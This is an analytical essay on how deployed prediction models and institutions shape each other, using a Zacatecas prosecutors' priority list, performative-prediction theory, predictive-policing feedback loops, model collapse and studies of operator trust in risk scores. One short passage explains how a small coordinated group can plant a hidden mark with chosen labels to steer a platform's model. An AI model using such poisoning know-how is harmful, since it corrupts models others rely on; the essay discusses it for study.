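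The parts of the office can also revise their rules at very different speeds. A prosecutor can change a habit overnight, and engineers can refit the model as often as new data allow. The present division into units is part of a prosecution policy that the office began to introduce in 2021, and the criminal code changes only when legislators act. Holland describes the same general pattern in *Complex Adaptive Systems*, a short primer, where he says that competition takes longer to settle at higher levels, so a world economy changes much more slowly than a department in a company. Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *Hidden order* (2014), a review of the 1995 book, gives his time ranges for adaptation in some natural systems: seconds to hours for the central nervous system, hours to days for the immune system, and years to millennia for most ecosystems.

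In Zacatecas, the problem is that prosecutors can adapt faster than the model. New habits appear in the log and change the model's inputs within about a week, but the label for a file can take six months to settle. A prosecutor could change how she works several times before retraining reflected the first change. Until then, the model would apply the old relation between activity and outcome to people who no longer worked that way.

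Holland adds three properties that he expected to find in all such systems. One is open-ended evolution, in which an initially simple system develops increasingly varied interactions and signals. The Zacatecas office has added a second model, for women at risk of renewed violence, but one addition is not enough to show such a trend. Another property is the lever point, a place where a simple intervention has a lasting, directed effect, as a vaccine does on the immune system. He admits that there is no theory for finding lever points. The definition of "finalised" is a good candidate in Zacatecas, because it determines every label in the training data. Engineers could relabel the old files so that a transfer no longer counted, refit the model and see how much the list changed. This test would not disrupt the prosecutors' work, but it also would not show whether staff would work differently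 under the new definition.

The third property is a hierarchy of boundaries, with small units inside larger ones. Holland considered boundaries essential because selection depends on individual histories. The Zacatecas data contain such histories for prosecutors and units, including each prosecutor's rank among colleagues, but none of the model's inputs describes how well anyone keeps records.

### Whether credit reaches the clerks

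Prosecutors, investigators and administrative staff all enter data in the Zacatecas case system. For a prosecutor who logs her own work and later reads the list, the chain is short, because a prompt entry may move her file up the ranking and remind her to finish it. A clerk who only keeps records is like the first rule in the chain. She does what Holland calls stage-setting, early work that makes a later success possible, but when the file closes months later, the closure goes into the prosecutor's figures.

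The weekly spot checks and quarterly audits can show that a clerk's entry is late or wrong, but not whether it affected a case or a prediction. Entering a week's updates in one batch saves time and seems to have few consequences for the clerk. A clerk also has a salary and professional standards, so careful record-keeping need not weaken as the uncredited rule did, even though outcomes don't reinforce it.

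Later work on classifier systems suggests that inspection may be a better substitute than it looks. In Holland's standard version, a rule's strength measured the reward it had received. Bull reports that Stewart Wilson's XCS, introduced in 1995, instead bred rules according to how accurately they predicted their consequences, and that it solved a number of well-known test problems optimally. The comparison is loose, because a clerk makes no predictions, but it gives some reason to check the quality of early work directly rather than rely on a share of some distant payoff.

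An office could build something closer to a bucket brigade by having the unit that takes over a transferred file mark whether the record was complete enough to work from, and send that mark back to whoever made the entries. This feedback would take a single local step and wouldn't have to wait for the case to end. The office could also follow the 1978 design. The case system already holds a dated sequence of events for every file, so analysts could start from the finished files and trace which early entries tended to come before a good result. The composite miners' shared pay note assigned credit more crudely, by giving every man in the team an equal part of the reward.

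All of these methods pass back credit for whatever the payoff measures, and Holland's algorithm does not correct a badly chosen payoff. If "finalised" includes hasty transfers, the people who set them up will get credit for them, so the label would have to be fixed before any of these methods is used.

### Agents, precepts and artifacts

In *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues adapt this theory to society and reduce it to three kinds of element. Agents are "bounded subsystems capable of interior processing", ranging from a thermostat to a person. Precepts are the internal rules and structures that drive an agent's behaviour. The term combines Holland's internal models with what other theorists call strategies. Artifacts are the results of that behaviour, such as buildings, laws and records, and include Holland's signals. A machine-learning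 system can be both an artifact and an agent.

The scheme suits an institution better than the classifier system does in two respects. First, it treats artifacts as a form of memory. A case file keeps its entries for years, whereas a signal on Holland's list disappears after one step unless a rule posts it again. Second, it takes account of beliefs. Martin and colleagues count people's theories about what causes a problem among the most important precepts, and they want product teams to write these theories down and compare them with those of everyone affected. The Zacatecas list rests on one such theory, that some files stay open because nobody notices they could be resolved. A victim whose case has stalled might have a different explanation.

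The scheme explains less about adaptation itself. It includes no strengths, bids or payoffs, so it doesn't explain how one precept wins out over another. It also defines agents so broadly that a thermostat qualifies, although its rule never changes. Finding agents in a prosecutor's office therefore shows very little about whether the office adapts.

The worked example has a similar limit. Martin and colleagues model a lender that uses credit scores. Repayments raise borrowers' average score and increase lending, while defaults do the opposite. They turn these links into equations, simulate 20 years, and in year 10 either lower the score needed for a loan or give longer terms to people with low scores. Each change increases the lender's profits over time. But the modellers make these changes from outside, and the simulated borrowers and lender never revise their own rules, so the example illustrates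 feedback but not adaptation in Holland's sense.

### Central direction and rules made by decree

Holland wrote in *Hidden Order*, as quoted in Inhabiting the Anthropocene, that complex adaptive systems hold together "without central direction". Martin and colleagues likewise list distributed control among the key characteristics of such systems. Each element responds to its own surroundings without information about the whole, like an ant that helps build a nest without a plan of it.

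A prosecutor's office does have a plan and somebody in charge of it. The attorney general of Zacatecas, Cristian Paul Camacho Osnay, co-wrote the study by Sobrino and colleagues and helped to conceive it. The office created the units, and the project team set the target and the length of the list. De Unánue and Sobrino recommend central direction of a sort in their twelfth thesis, which makes stakeholders responsible for choosing the objectives, the models and the ethical criteria. In Holland's programs, nobody chooses an objective for the agents. They have to keep up their supplies of whatever they need, and those that do so efficiently count as fit.

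Another difference is that a directive from the attorney general can abolish a practice in a day, however well it was working. In a classifier system, a new rule has to outbid the established ones before it has any effect, and an old rule that has worked well is hard to displace.

This objection should not carry too much weight. Holland regularly used economies as examples, including the companies and departments inside them, and companies have directors who give orders. *CompLex* (2024) notes that legal systems, where rules are normally made by decree, share several features with complex adaptive systems, although legal theorists have mostly argued this in qualitative terms. Staff may also ignore a decree, and prosecutors in Zacatecas are free to ignore the list altogether. How far the office is centrally directed therefore depends on how staff respond to instructions.

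Holland also had many agents in mind. In a 1993 abstract for the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for the study of complexity, he refers to "large numbers of diverse, interacting agents that learn as they interact", but gives no minimum. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which applies the same vocabulary to deployed AI, argues that size alone does not make a system complex. A state prosecutor's office probably has enough staff to meet any reasonable threshold, but the technical side of the data product has only one model in use and one team maintaining it. The closest thing there to Holland's competition took place before deployment, when the team tested several learning methods on past dates and kept the one with the highest precision at 300. The engineers made that choice, and the rejected methods did not stay in the system to compete again.

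### Holland's objection to equilibrium

Forrest and Mitchell write that Holland considered a system in stable equilibrium "essentially dead". When he began, researchers in economics and biology mostly tried to find the stable state a system would move towards. He thought this was the wrong focus, because agents keep inventing new rules, which changes the conditions other agents face. Holland concluded that optimal or steady states are short-lived at best in such systems, and that mathematics built around fixed points is of limited help. The three-rule chain above would settle at 500 only if the reward stayed the same and no new rule joined the competition.

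De Unánue and Sobrino reject "equilibrium-seeking" in one passage, in favour of continuous involvement by the institution. Yet they later consider the objection that deploying a model changes the conditions under which it was evaluated. They answer it partly by looking for fixed points, where predictions match the outcomes that follow from acting on them, and partly by continuous monitoring. The two positions are compatible if the fixed point is a temporary target that moves whenever people change their behaviour. But if a retrained model settled permanently, that would be evidence that the office is less like Holland's systems than they believe.

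### What would show the label to be wrong

Conditional action, parallel activity and modularity are plainly present in Zacatecas, although the modularity came from a management decision. Adaptation is doubtful, because nobody has yet documented it among the staff. De Unánue and Sobrino illustrate their second thesis with a diagram that runs from the model to decisions, then to a changed system, new data and an updated model. This loop requires only the model to revise its rule, so the diagram depicts the feedback claim and not the system claim.

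Holland's theory is itself in dispute, so even a perfect match with it would prove less than it seems to. Forrest and Mitchell, who admire the theory, report that its most controversial aspect is how far experiments or mathematics can show that his principles govern the behaviour of adaptive systems. They value the principles as unifying ideas whatever the answer. The supporting evidence comes largely from simulations. In the Santa Fe Institute's artificial stock market, Holland and several economists replaced perfectly rational traders with traders who learned to forecast prices, and the simulated market reproduced some otherwise puzzling features of real ones. Another simulation, Echo, produced populations in which most species are rare, as in nature. These results show that a mechanism could produce a pattern, which is all Holland wanted from such models, but they don't rule out other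 mechanisms that would produce it equally well.

The classifier system also has a mixed record. Bull writes that people who tried Holland's full version struggled to get the intended behaviour despite many modifications, and that interest faded until simpler designs did better. A program written to embody the principles did not reliably adapt as planned, so it would be rash to assume that an office will adapt because it resembles the program. Bull's account does not support De Unánue and Sobrino's claim that their theses "apply necessarily".

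Holland saw no need for exact definitions, and pointed out that biology has advanced without a sharp definition of life. That is reasonable for a research programme, but anyone who applies the label to a particular office needs to say what would count against it. One check is to list the changes in working practice over two or three years and find out where each began. If nearly all of them began with a directive, the office is a managed organisation with a feedback loop in its data. A second check is whether habits spread. The office already has closure figures for every prosecutor, so a researcher could observe how the most effective prosecutors work and whether colleagues adopt their methods. If nobody does, nothing in the office corresponds to strength in Holland's scheme.

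For a third check, a researcher could borrow the design of the artificial stock market and simulate the office twice, once with staff who keep their present habits and once with staff who adjust them according to results. The researcher would then compare both simulations with months of real data used in neither. If the simulation with fixed habits matched the data just as well, there would be no reason to call the office a complex adaptive system.

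## How decisions change the data that retrain the model

The weekly list could change the retraining data even if everyone in the Zacatecas office kept the same habits for years. A high score may prompt a telephone call that changes how a case ends, and the engineers use the label that records that ending in the next round of retraining.

A decision can affect the training data in three ways, and they have different remedies. It can change an outcome, as when the call leads to a settlement. It can determine whether anyone learns the outcome, since a bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. It can give people a reason to change what the score measures, for instance by closing a few credit lines before they apply for a loan.

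### When a forecast changes its own outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it forecasts. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts have the opposite effect, because drivers who hear that a road is clear fill it up. In medicine, predictions are often meant to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that doctors want a timely warning of a disease so that they can prevent it.

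Economists worried about this long before machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023; journal version 2025), a review named after the earlier paper, begins with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any authoritative forecast would change the economy. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true. Their argument can be shown on a graph of the outcome against the forecast that caused it, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, the curve must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast equals the outcome.

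If the outcome changes abruptly as the forecast changes, there may be no forecast that matches the outcome it produces. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 when the forecast is below one half and 0 when it is above. A forecaster who keeps changing the forecast to match the last outcome will alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely.

### The convergence condition

Machine-learning theory normally assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution, whatever model is in use. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with a distribution map, D(θ). Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that engineers adjust when they fit it, and D(θ) is the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results when people act on that model's predictions. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

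PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z that come from D(θ)

The loss ℓ measures how bad a prediction is. Because θ appears twice, a change in the model affects both the predictions and the cases.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that this one produces, so that retraining on those data returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a single stable model if

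ε < γ ÷ β

The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the distribution can move per unit change in the parameters. The strong convexity, γ, measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of its minimum, and so how firmly the data determine the best parameters. The smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or parameters change. Each round of retraining leaves at most εβ/γ of the previous distance to the stable model, so retraining is guaranteed to converge if people respond weakly enough to a change of model to keep this ratio below 1.

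Suppose an office issues a single forecast, θ, of how many days a routine request will take, and staff pace their work by it. The average request then takes 10 + 0.5θ days. With squared loss, (outcome − θ)², the best forecast is the average outcome in the data, so each retraining sets the new forecast to the average that the old one produced. For this loss, γ and β are both 2, and the condition becomes ε < 1. If the forecast changes only the average outcome, ε is the absolute value of θ's coefficient. Each case in the table starts from a forecast of 0.

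| Retraining round | Average is 10 + 0.5θ | Average is 10 + 1.2θ | Average is 10 − 0.5θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 | 5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 | 6.25 |
| Long run | 20 | grows without limit | 6.67 |

In the middle column, each extra day in the forecast adds more than a day of work, so each retraining makes matters worse. In the last column, staff hurry when the forecast is long, and the forecasts swing above and below the stable value before settling.

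Perdomo and colleagues also found that if any one of their conditions fails, retraining never settles in some cases. Their guarantee covers models whose parameters are fitted by minimising a strongly convex loss. A random forest is not fitted this way, so the Zacatecas engineers could find out whether retraining would settle only by observing it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report later work that measures sensitivity in terms of predictions instead of parameters, which relaxes the requirement for models such as neural networks.

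### A stable model need not be the best one

Now suppose that longer forecasts also make the work more erratic, so that the variance of the outcome is 2θ. The retraining sequence stays the same, because squared loss follows the average. The performative risk is the variance plus the squared gap between the average and the forecast:

PR(θ) = 2θ + (10 − 0.5θ)²

| Forecast | Average days taken | Variance | Performative risk |
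|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 16 | 18 | 32 | 36 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

The stable forecast of 20 has a loss of 40, while a forecast of 16 has the lowest possible loss, 36. An engineer would have trouble discovering this from the office's records. With a forecast of 20, requests take exactly 20 days on average, so the forecast looks accurate, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers. With a forecast of 16, requests take 18 days on average, so the better model looks biased. An engineer who tried to correct this bias would raise the forecast to 18, then to 19, and eventually return to 20.

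People waiting for an answer would prefer the forecast of 0, which is the least accurate in the table but gets their requests done in 10 days. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) calls accuracy a paradoxical notion in such cases, because the predictions determine the actions that produce the outcomes. An office that wants shorter waits has to include waiting time in its objective, since lower prediction error does not guarantee them.

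A model can even achieve low performative risk by making some people worse off. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which means fitting current data better, from steering, which means moving people towards outcomes that suit the model's owner. A coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues, recast here as lending, illustrates steering. Two groups of borrowers would repay 70% and 30% of the time if nobody scored them. Scoring pushes each group's repayment rate further from 50%, by a fifth of the gap between the predicted rate and 50%. The stable model predicts 75% and 25%, which match the actual rates. The model with the lowest performative risk predicts about 83% and 17%, although the actual rates are about 77% and 23%. Its average loss is still slightly lower than the stable model's, 0.183 against 0.188, because lopsided outcomes are easier to predict, but the weaker group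 defaults more often than it would under the stable model.

The danger is smaller when people respond only weakly to the model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under similar conditions, every stable model lies close to every optimal one, and that the largest possible gap is proportional to the sensitivity. When people respond strongly, finding the best model takes experiments, because nobody can observe the data a model produces until it is deployed. This is again Holland's trade-off between exploration and exploitation, except that people bear the consequences of each trial.

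### Crimes that nobody is there to record

Records can become misleading even when outcomes stay the same. Statisticians call labels selective when an earlier decision determines which cases get one. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) give examples in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*: employers see only the performance of people they hired, and researchers can observe reoffending only among released prisoners.

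Their main case is software that tells police where to patrol. It can be modelled as an urn with red balls for one area and black balls for another. Each morning an officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour. The proportions in the urn are the department's estimate of where crime happens, and they also determine how likely she is to visit each area next.

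If both areas have the same crime rate, this procedure never reveals it. The long-run share of visits to each area is random, with odds that depend only on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one area and 11% in the other, she will eventually make almost all her visits to the second. Patrols do not affect crime in this model, so the whole effect comes from what the department records.

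Ensign and colleagues then ran the urn model on estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. If patrols had been proportional to estimated drug use, the busier of the two areas with the most past incidents would have received 56.7% of them. The simulation instead moved towards sending all patrols there.

Reports from residents weaken the effect considerably, because people can call the police from areas without a patrol. If reports count for half of the data, the area with the 10% rate gets 46.4% of visits under Ensign and colleagues' formula, close to its correct share of 47.6%. In Oakland, the busier area would get about 60%, compared with a correct share of 56.7%. These figures generously assume that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. In the researchers' simulations, PredPol, a commercial system that treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes with aftershocks, remained prone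 to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents.

The department can correct the bias in its own discoveries with a simple filter that discards more of the incidents found in areas where officers spend more time. If an officer spends 90% of her days in one area, the department discards 90% of the incidents she finds there and 10% of those she finds in the other area. Survey statisticians get the same result by giving less weight to people they were more likely to sample. With this filter, PredPol's predictions were noisy but fluctuated around the right ratio in 300 simulated years. The filter works only if every area has some chance of a visit, because no weighting can recover data from a place officers never visit.

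These results all come from simulations and don't measure how far any police force has gone wrong. Real patrols may also deter crime, which would lower the counts rather than raise them. The Zacatecas list is less exposed to the feedback problem because unlisted files also get labels.

### Applicants who adapt to the score

In the standard theory of strategic behaviour, a bank announces its scoring rule, and each applicant changes her details as long as the better score is worth more to her than the effort. These changes do not affect whether she would repay, so the changed details predict repayment less well.

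Perdomo and colleagues used a public credit dataset to simulate repeated retraining as applicants changed their data in response to the model. Applicants could alter some inputs, such as the number of open credit lines, but not others, such as their age. Retraining settled after a few rounds when changes were difficult, but diverged when they were very easy. The starting data came from real people, but the researchers chose the formula for how applicants would respond.

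An applicant who pays off a debt improves her score and probably her chance of repaying a new loan, so a lender shouldn't treat every response to its scoring rule as cheating. The theory usually assumes that everyone knows the rule and responds perfectly, but real applicants often don't. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that the stable points can disappear if even some applicants do not act strategically, and that the supposedly optimal rules place a heavy burden on the people they score.

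People can also coordinate. Suppose that a group adds the same unusual mark to its data, such as a hidden watermark in its videos, and attaches the label it wants the model to learn. If the group makes up a share α of the training data and the mark otherwise occurs with frequency ξ, then a platform that fits its data perfectly will respond to the mark as the group wants with a probability of at least

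1 − ξ(1 − α) ÷ α

For a group of 1% and a mark that occurs once in a thousand cases, this comes to about 90%. Musicians or drivers who depend on a platform could use this method to get more exposure or better pay. A small group can therefore change a model's behaviour without visibly changing the rest of the data.

### Lending rules with delayed effects

In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied what happens to borrowers after a bank adopts a rule meant to protect a disadvantaged group. They used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with repayment records for black and white borrowers. In their simulation, a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150, so a loan raises a person's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds.

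Suppose the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. Without a fairness rule, it lends only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying, so its loans help the average borrower. A rule that requires equal lending rates for both groups makes it lower the threshold for black applicants, whose scores are lower on average in these data. In the simulation, the bank lowered it so far that the group's average score fell. When a default cost ten times the profit on a repaid loan, the bank was so cautious that the same rule did not lower the group's average. Another rule, which equalises lending rates among people who would repay, did not lower the average in either case.

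The result depends on the assumed gains and losses in score, and Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal does not affect an applicant's score. They follow borrowers for only one round. They also find that the rules do harm in fewer situations if the bank has been underestimating how well the disadvantaged group repays. Within those limits, the study gives a reason to check fairness after the decisions have affected people. Otherwise, a bank that retrained its model on the results could mistake the damage done by its own loans for evidence that the group was a bad risk.

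### Separating deployment from other causes of drift

Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. A recession or a new criminal code can cause drift even in a model that nobody uses, and Perdomo and colleagues accordingly treat performativity as only one source of drift. Deployment causes no further drift if retraining reaches a stable model and people keep responding in the same way. De Unánue and Sobrino therefore go too far in calling drift the inevitable consequence of the loop between a model and the system it acts on.

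To tell the sources apart, an office has to keep its old predictions. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a model as an intervention, like giving a patient a drug. Analysts then use the recorded prediction as an extra input and estimate how much it changed the outcome. But the prediction is calculated from the other inputs, so if two people with the same details always receive the same score, analysts can't directly see what a different score would have done. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that random variation in the predictions solves this problem, and that predictions with only a few possible values can also help.

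The Zacatecas list is such a case. The files ranked 300th and 301st have nearly the same score, but only the 300th goes to staff as a priority. The office could estimate the effect of being on the list by comparing files just above and just below the cut-off over many weeks. This would need only the stored rankings, but it would provide little evidence about files near the top. The planned trial would measure the effect more directly.

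### Models that train on generated data

Language and image models create a more direct loop, because their output is data. People post generated text on the web, and developers collect it and train the next model on it. This can reduce the next model's quality, a problem researchers call model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes the usual signs: common patterns become more common, rare ones disappear, and the output grows more uniform.

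The effect occurs even when the model is just a bell curve, fitted first to 100 real measurements and then, in each generation, to 100 values drawn from the previous curve. With a sample of 100, the usual maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is 1% too low on average, so the expected variance falls by 1% per generation and is about 37% of its original value after 100 generations. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a proof that the variance eventually shrinks to zero. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) adds that the minimum expected damage at first grows with the square of the number of generations.

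These results concern the case where generated data completely replace real data. *The Deterministic Horizon* also finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the result. *Context Collapse* (2026), however, reports a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. The two findings seem to conflict partly because they concern different problems. In the bell-curve case, each model is worse than the last, while in Dohmatob and colleagues' case, extra data stop helping. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes that definitions of collapse vary, and uses the term for a model that does much worse than it would with the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a model can collapse even if its quality holds steady across generations.

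Researchers also disagree about whether developers can avoid model collapse by adding generated data to the old data instead of replacing the old data. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, one study proved that this keeps the error in linear regression from growing without limit, and another found that the error levels off. Others argue that it only delays collapse and that each generation may need fresh real data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect the question to performative stability, noting that retraining a generative model converges if the share of generated data is small enough.

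Xie and Hu say that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that researchers generally consider it irreversible. Their claim fits a closed loop better than it fits what developers do. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, note that synthetic data can make models worse but was central to the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1. A developer who checks generated solutions and keeps only the correct ones adds outside information each time, which doesn't happen in the bell-curve example. The danger is greater when developers collect text from the web without knowing where it came from.

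Collapse of this kind does not directly threaten the Zacatecas list, because the random forest produces scores and the office's own work determines the outcome of each file. It could if staff let a language model write the case accounts and engineers later used those accounts as training data.

### Whether a fixed point is worth looking for

Holland thought that fixed points explain little about adaptive systems, because agents keep inventing new rules. Perdomo and colleagues regard retraining as a natural way to reach a fixed point. The two views differ because Perdomo and colleagues assume that the distribution map never changes, so an office that deploys the same model in two different years must get data from the same distribution both times.

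In the forecast example, if staff start to respond more strongly, so that the average becomes 10 + 0.6θ, the stable forecast moves from 20 to 25. Retraining under the old response halved the remaining distance in each round and took three rounds to get from 0 to 17.5. Where labels take six months to settle, as in Zacatecas, three rounds take at least a year and a half. If staff change their response every few months, the engineers will never catch up and Holland is right about that office, but if the response lasts for ten years, the fixed point explains most of what happens. The speed of retraining and the speed at which staff change their response can both be measured, so the dispute can be settled one institution at a time.

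A temporary fixed point would reconcile De Unánue and Sobrino's two positions on equilibrium, but it is a poor answer to the objection that deployment invalidates any earlier evaluation. De Unánue and Sobrino say in their fourth thesis that a model should be judged by its effects compared with current practice. A stability test compares a model only with other models, on data that the first model helped to produce. The forecast of 20 days would pass this test even if requests had taken 12 days before the office issued any forecasts. The other half of their answer, continuous monitoring by people who can revise the objectives, is much stronger and doesn't require a fixed point. Stability could still be useful as an alarm, because if retraining has produced nearly the same model for two years and then produces a different one, something outside the model has probably changed.

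Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, supports part of each position. He answers Morgenstern's objection by proving that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, no matter how the predictions influence the data. He also shows that such predictions are often undesirable, so accurate prediction is a poor goal for an institution, as De Unánue and Sobrino maintain. Their complaint that this field treats performativity as a technical problem is only partly fair, because Hardt and Mendler-Dünner devote much of their review to power. They measure a firm's power by how far it can change people's data or behaviour by changing its algorithm. In a simple model, a monopoly has the most of this power, and two firms with identical services have none.

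### Several models and changing institutions

Later work relaxes some of the original assumptions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe versions in which several organisations retrain at once, each affecting the others' data. Retraining still reaches a stable point if their combined influence is weak enough. Suppose two offices share staff, and the average request in each takes 10 days, plus 0.5 times its own forecast, plus 0.6 times the other's. If only one office retrains, its forecast converges, so an engineer who tested either model alone would find nothing wrong. But if both retrain from 0, their forecasts go to 10, 21 and 33.1 days, and keep growing.

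This is a good argument for extending the analysis beyond one model. Zacatecas now has two models, and if prosecutors drop listed files to deal with urgent cases of violence, the second model will affect the first model's labels. No one has reported whether this happens.

Other extensions make today's data depend on earlier conditions as well as on the current model. A backlog has this effect, because files that staff neglected last year are still in it. In some versions, people lose trust after inaccurate predictions and respond less to later ones. Their response changes over time, but it follows a rule that the researchers specified in advance.

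An institution can act in ways that no such rule covers. Managers may redefine "finalised", or a court may forbid the use of a feature. Researchers could add each known possibility to the distribution map, and the mathematics would still apply, but Holland objects that adaptive agents come up with responses nobody had listed. De Unánue and Sobrino propose extending performative prediction to institutional dynamics but leave that to future work, so the part of their system claim that goes beyond feedback has no mathematical form yet.

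The system claim could still be tested by measurement. An office that issued forecasts could vary them slightly at random and re-estimate the coefficient on θ after every retraining. If the coefficient stayed near 0.5 for years, a single feedback loop would describe the office well. If it shifted repeatedly, and the shifts followed changes that staff or managers made because of earlier results, the office would have evidence of the mutual adjustment that the claim requires.

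## How operators adapt to a model's output

In the forecast example, one coefficient represented everything staff do when they see a forecast. Whether it stays constant for years depends on the operators. These are the people, and now sometimes AI agents, who enter data for a model, read its output or act on it. Courts, child-welfare offices and hospitals have used such tools long enough for researchers to study how staff respond.

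| How operators adapt | What encourages it | Where it might show |
|---|---|---|
| They follow the output too readily | It saves time, and the tool can take the blame | Decisions follow the score even when it is wrong |
| They override it | They distrust it, have other aims or know something it leaves out | Decisions depart from the recommendations, perhaps more each year |
| They apply it unevenly | They hold stereotypes or count the same fact twice | People with equal scores get different decisions |
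| They work around it | It adds work, or causes trouble for clients | Eligible cases never pass through the tool |
| They lose skill | The tool does the part they used to practise | Results get worse when the tool is off |
| They change what they record | An entry affects a score or a target | Entries cluster just before scoring and lead to nothing |

None of these signs proves that something has gone wrong. Staff who override a bad score improve the decision, so a count of overrides is hard to interpret until somebody checks how the cases turned out.

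### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool even when available information shows it is wrong. It leads people to act on bad recommendations (commission errors) and to miss problems the tool did not flag (omission errors). *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews earlier research and reports that time pressure and complex tasks make the bias worse, while having to answer for a decision reduces it. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than they are. Giving them some control over the output makes them more willing to use the tool.

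An experiment by Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, measured how much weight people give to a score. The 554 American participants, recruited online, each read short profiles of 25 criminal defendants. They estimated the chance that each defendant, if released before trial, would be arrested or fail to appear in court. Some participants also saw a risk score from a model. All the defendants had in fact gone free before trial, so the researchers knew the outcomes. They defined the influence of the score on the estimates for each defendant as

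influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) ÷ (score − average estimate without it)

If the score is 50%, and people estimate 30% without seeing it and 42% if they see it, the score shifts the estimate by 12 of a possible 20 points, so its influence is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6. The average influence in the experiment was 0.61, so participants gave the score somewhat more weight than their own judgement. In the table, accuracy is 1 minus the mean squared gap between estimate and outcome.

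| Who made the estimates | Accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People shown the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the score helped participants, but they still did worse than the score alone, so on average their changes to it reduced accuracy. The most confident participants tended to be the least accurate, and participants' opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on their 25 cases. Of the 156 participants who described their method, the ten who copied the score every time did best.

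Participants also used the score differently for black and white defendants. When the score was higher than their unaided estimate, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white ones, but when it was lower, there was almost no difference. Participants went above the score in 30% of their estimates for black defendants and 22% for white ones. This was partly because they raised their estimates for defendants with many earlier convictions, which the score already took into account, and black defendants in the data had more convictions.

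The participants had little chance of improving on the model, because they saw only the five facts it used plus each defendant's race and gender. A judge also hears from lawyers and sees the defendant. The experiment is good evidence that people adjust scores badly when they have no useful information beyond the model's inputs, but weaker evidence about how judges adjust them in court.

### A score can change what people care about

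A score may also change how much weight a decision-maker gives to risk. Judges are supposed to weigh the risk of releasing a defendant against the defendant's liberty. If a score draws their attention to risk, they may detain more people even when their estimates of risk have not changed.

A second experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021), separated the two effects. The researchers assigned 2,140 participants to pretrial cases or to applications for government home-improvement loans. A quarter of the participants estimated risks and the rest only made decisions, because asking them for estimates would itself have drawn their attention to risk. Some people in each group saw a score. The researchers used the average estimate for each case as the risk that the decision-makers probably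 perceived. If the score only improved people's estimates, cases with the same perceived risk should have received the same decisions with or without it.

In experiments on pretrial and loan decisions, seeing risk scores improved participants' estimates of risk but also changed how they weighed it. In the pretrial cases, participants who saw scores reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan cases, they became more cautious at every level of risk, which cut government aid by 8.3%. Both figures come from simulations that compared the observed behaviour with a hypothetical case where the scores only improved estimates. The participants were members of the public, and the effect could be quite different in size among officials. Still, a test of the model's accuracy would measure only the better estimates and miss the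 change in how people made decisions.

The Zacatecas list could have a similar effect. Prosecutors who read it every week might start to care more about finishing files and less about how serious the crimes are. The office could check by comparing how much time prosecutors spend on serious and minor cases with similar scores, before and after they start receiving the list.

### Judges with priorities of their own

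In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment in every pretrial decision. The tool recommended immediate release without money bail for 90% of defendants. According to Green and Chen's summary of a study by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, the actual rate of such releases rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its old level. The judges' response to the tool apparently changed over time, whereas the theory of performative prediction normally assumes that people keep responding to a model in the same way.

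The judges' incentives may explain part of this. The public may blame a judge for releasing someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out if she detains someone who would have caused no trouble, and the training data doesn't record that mistake either.

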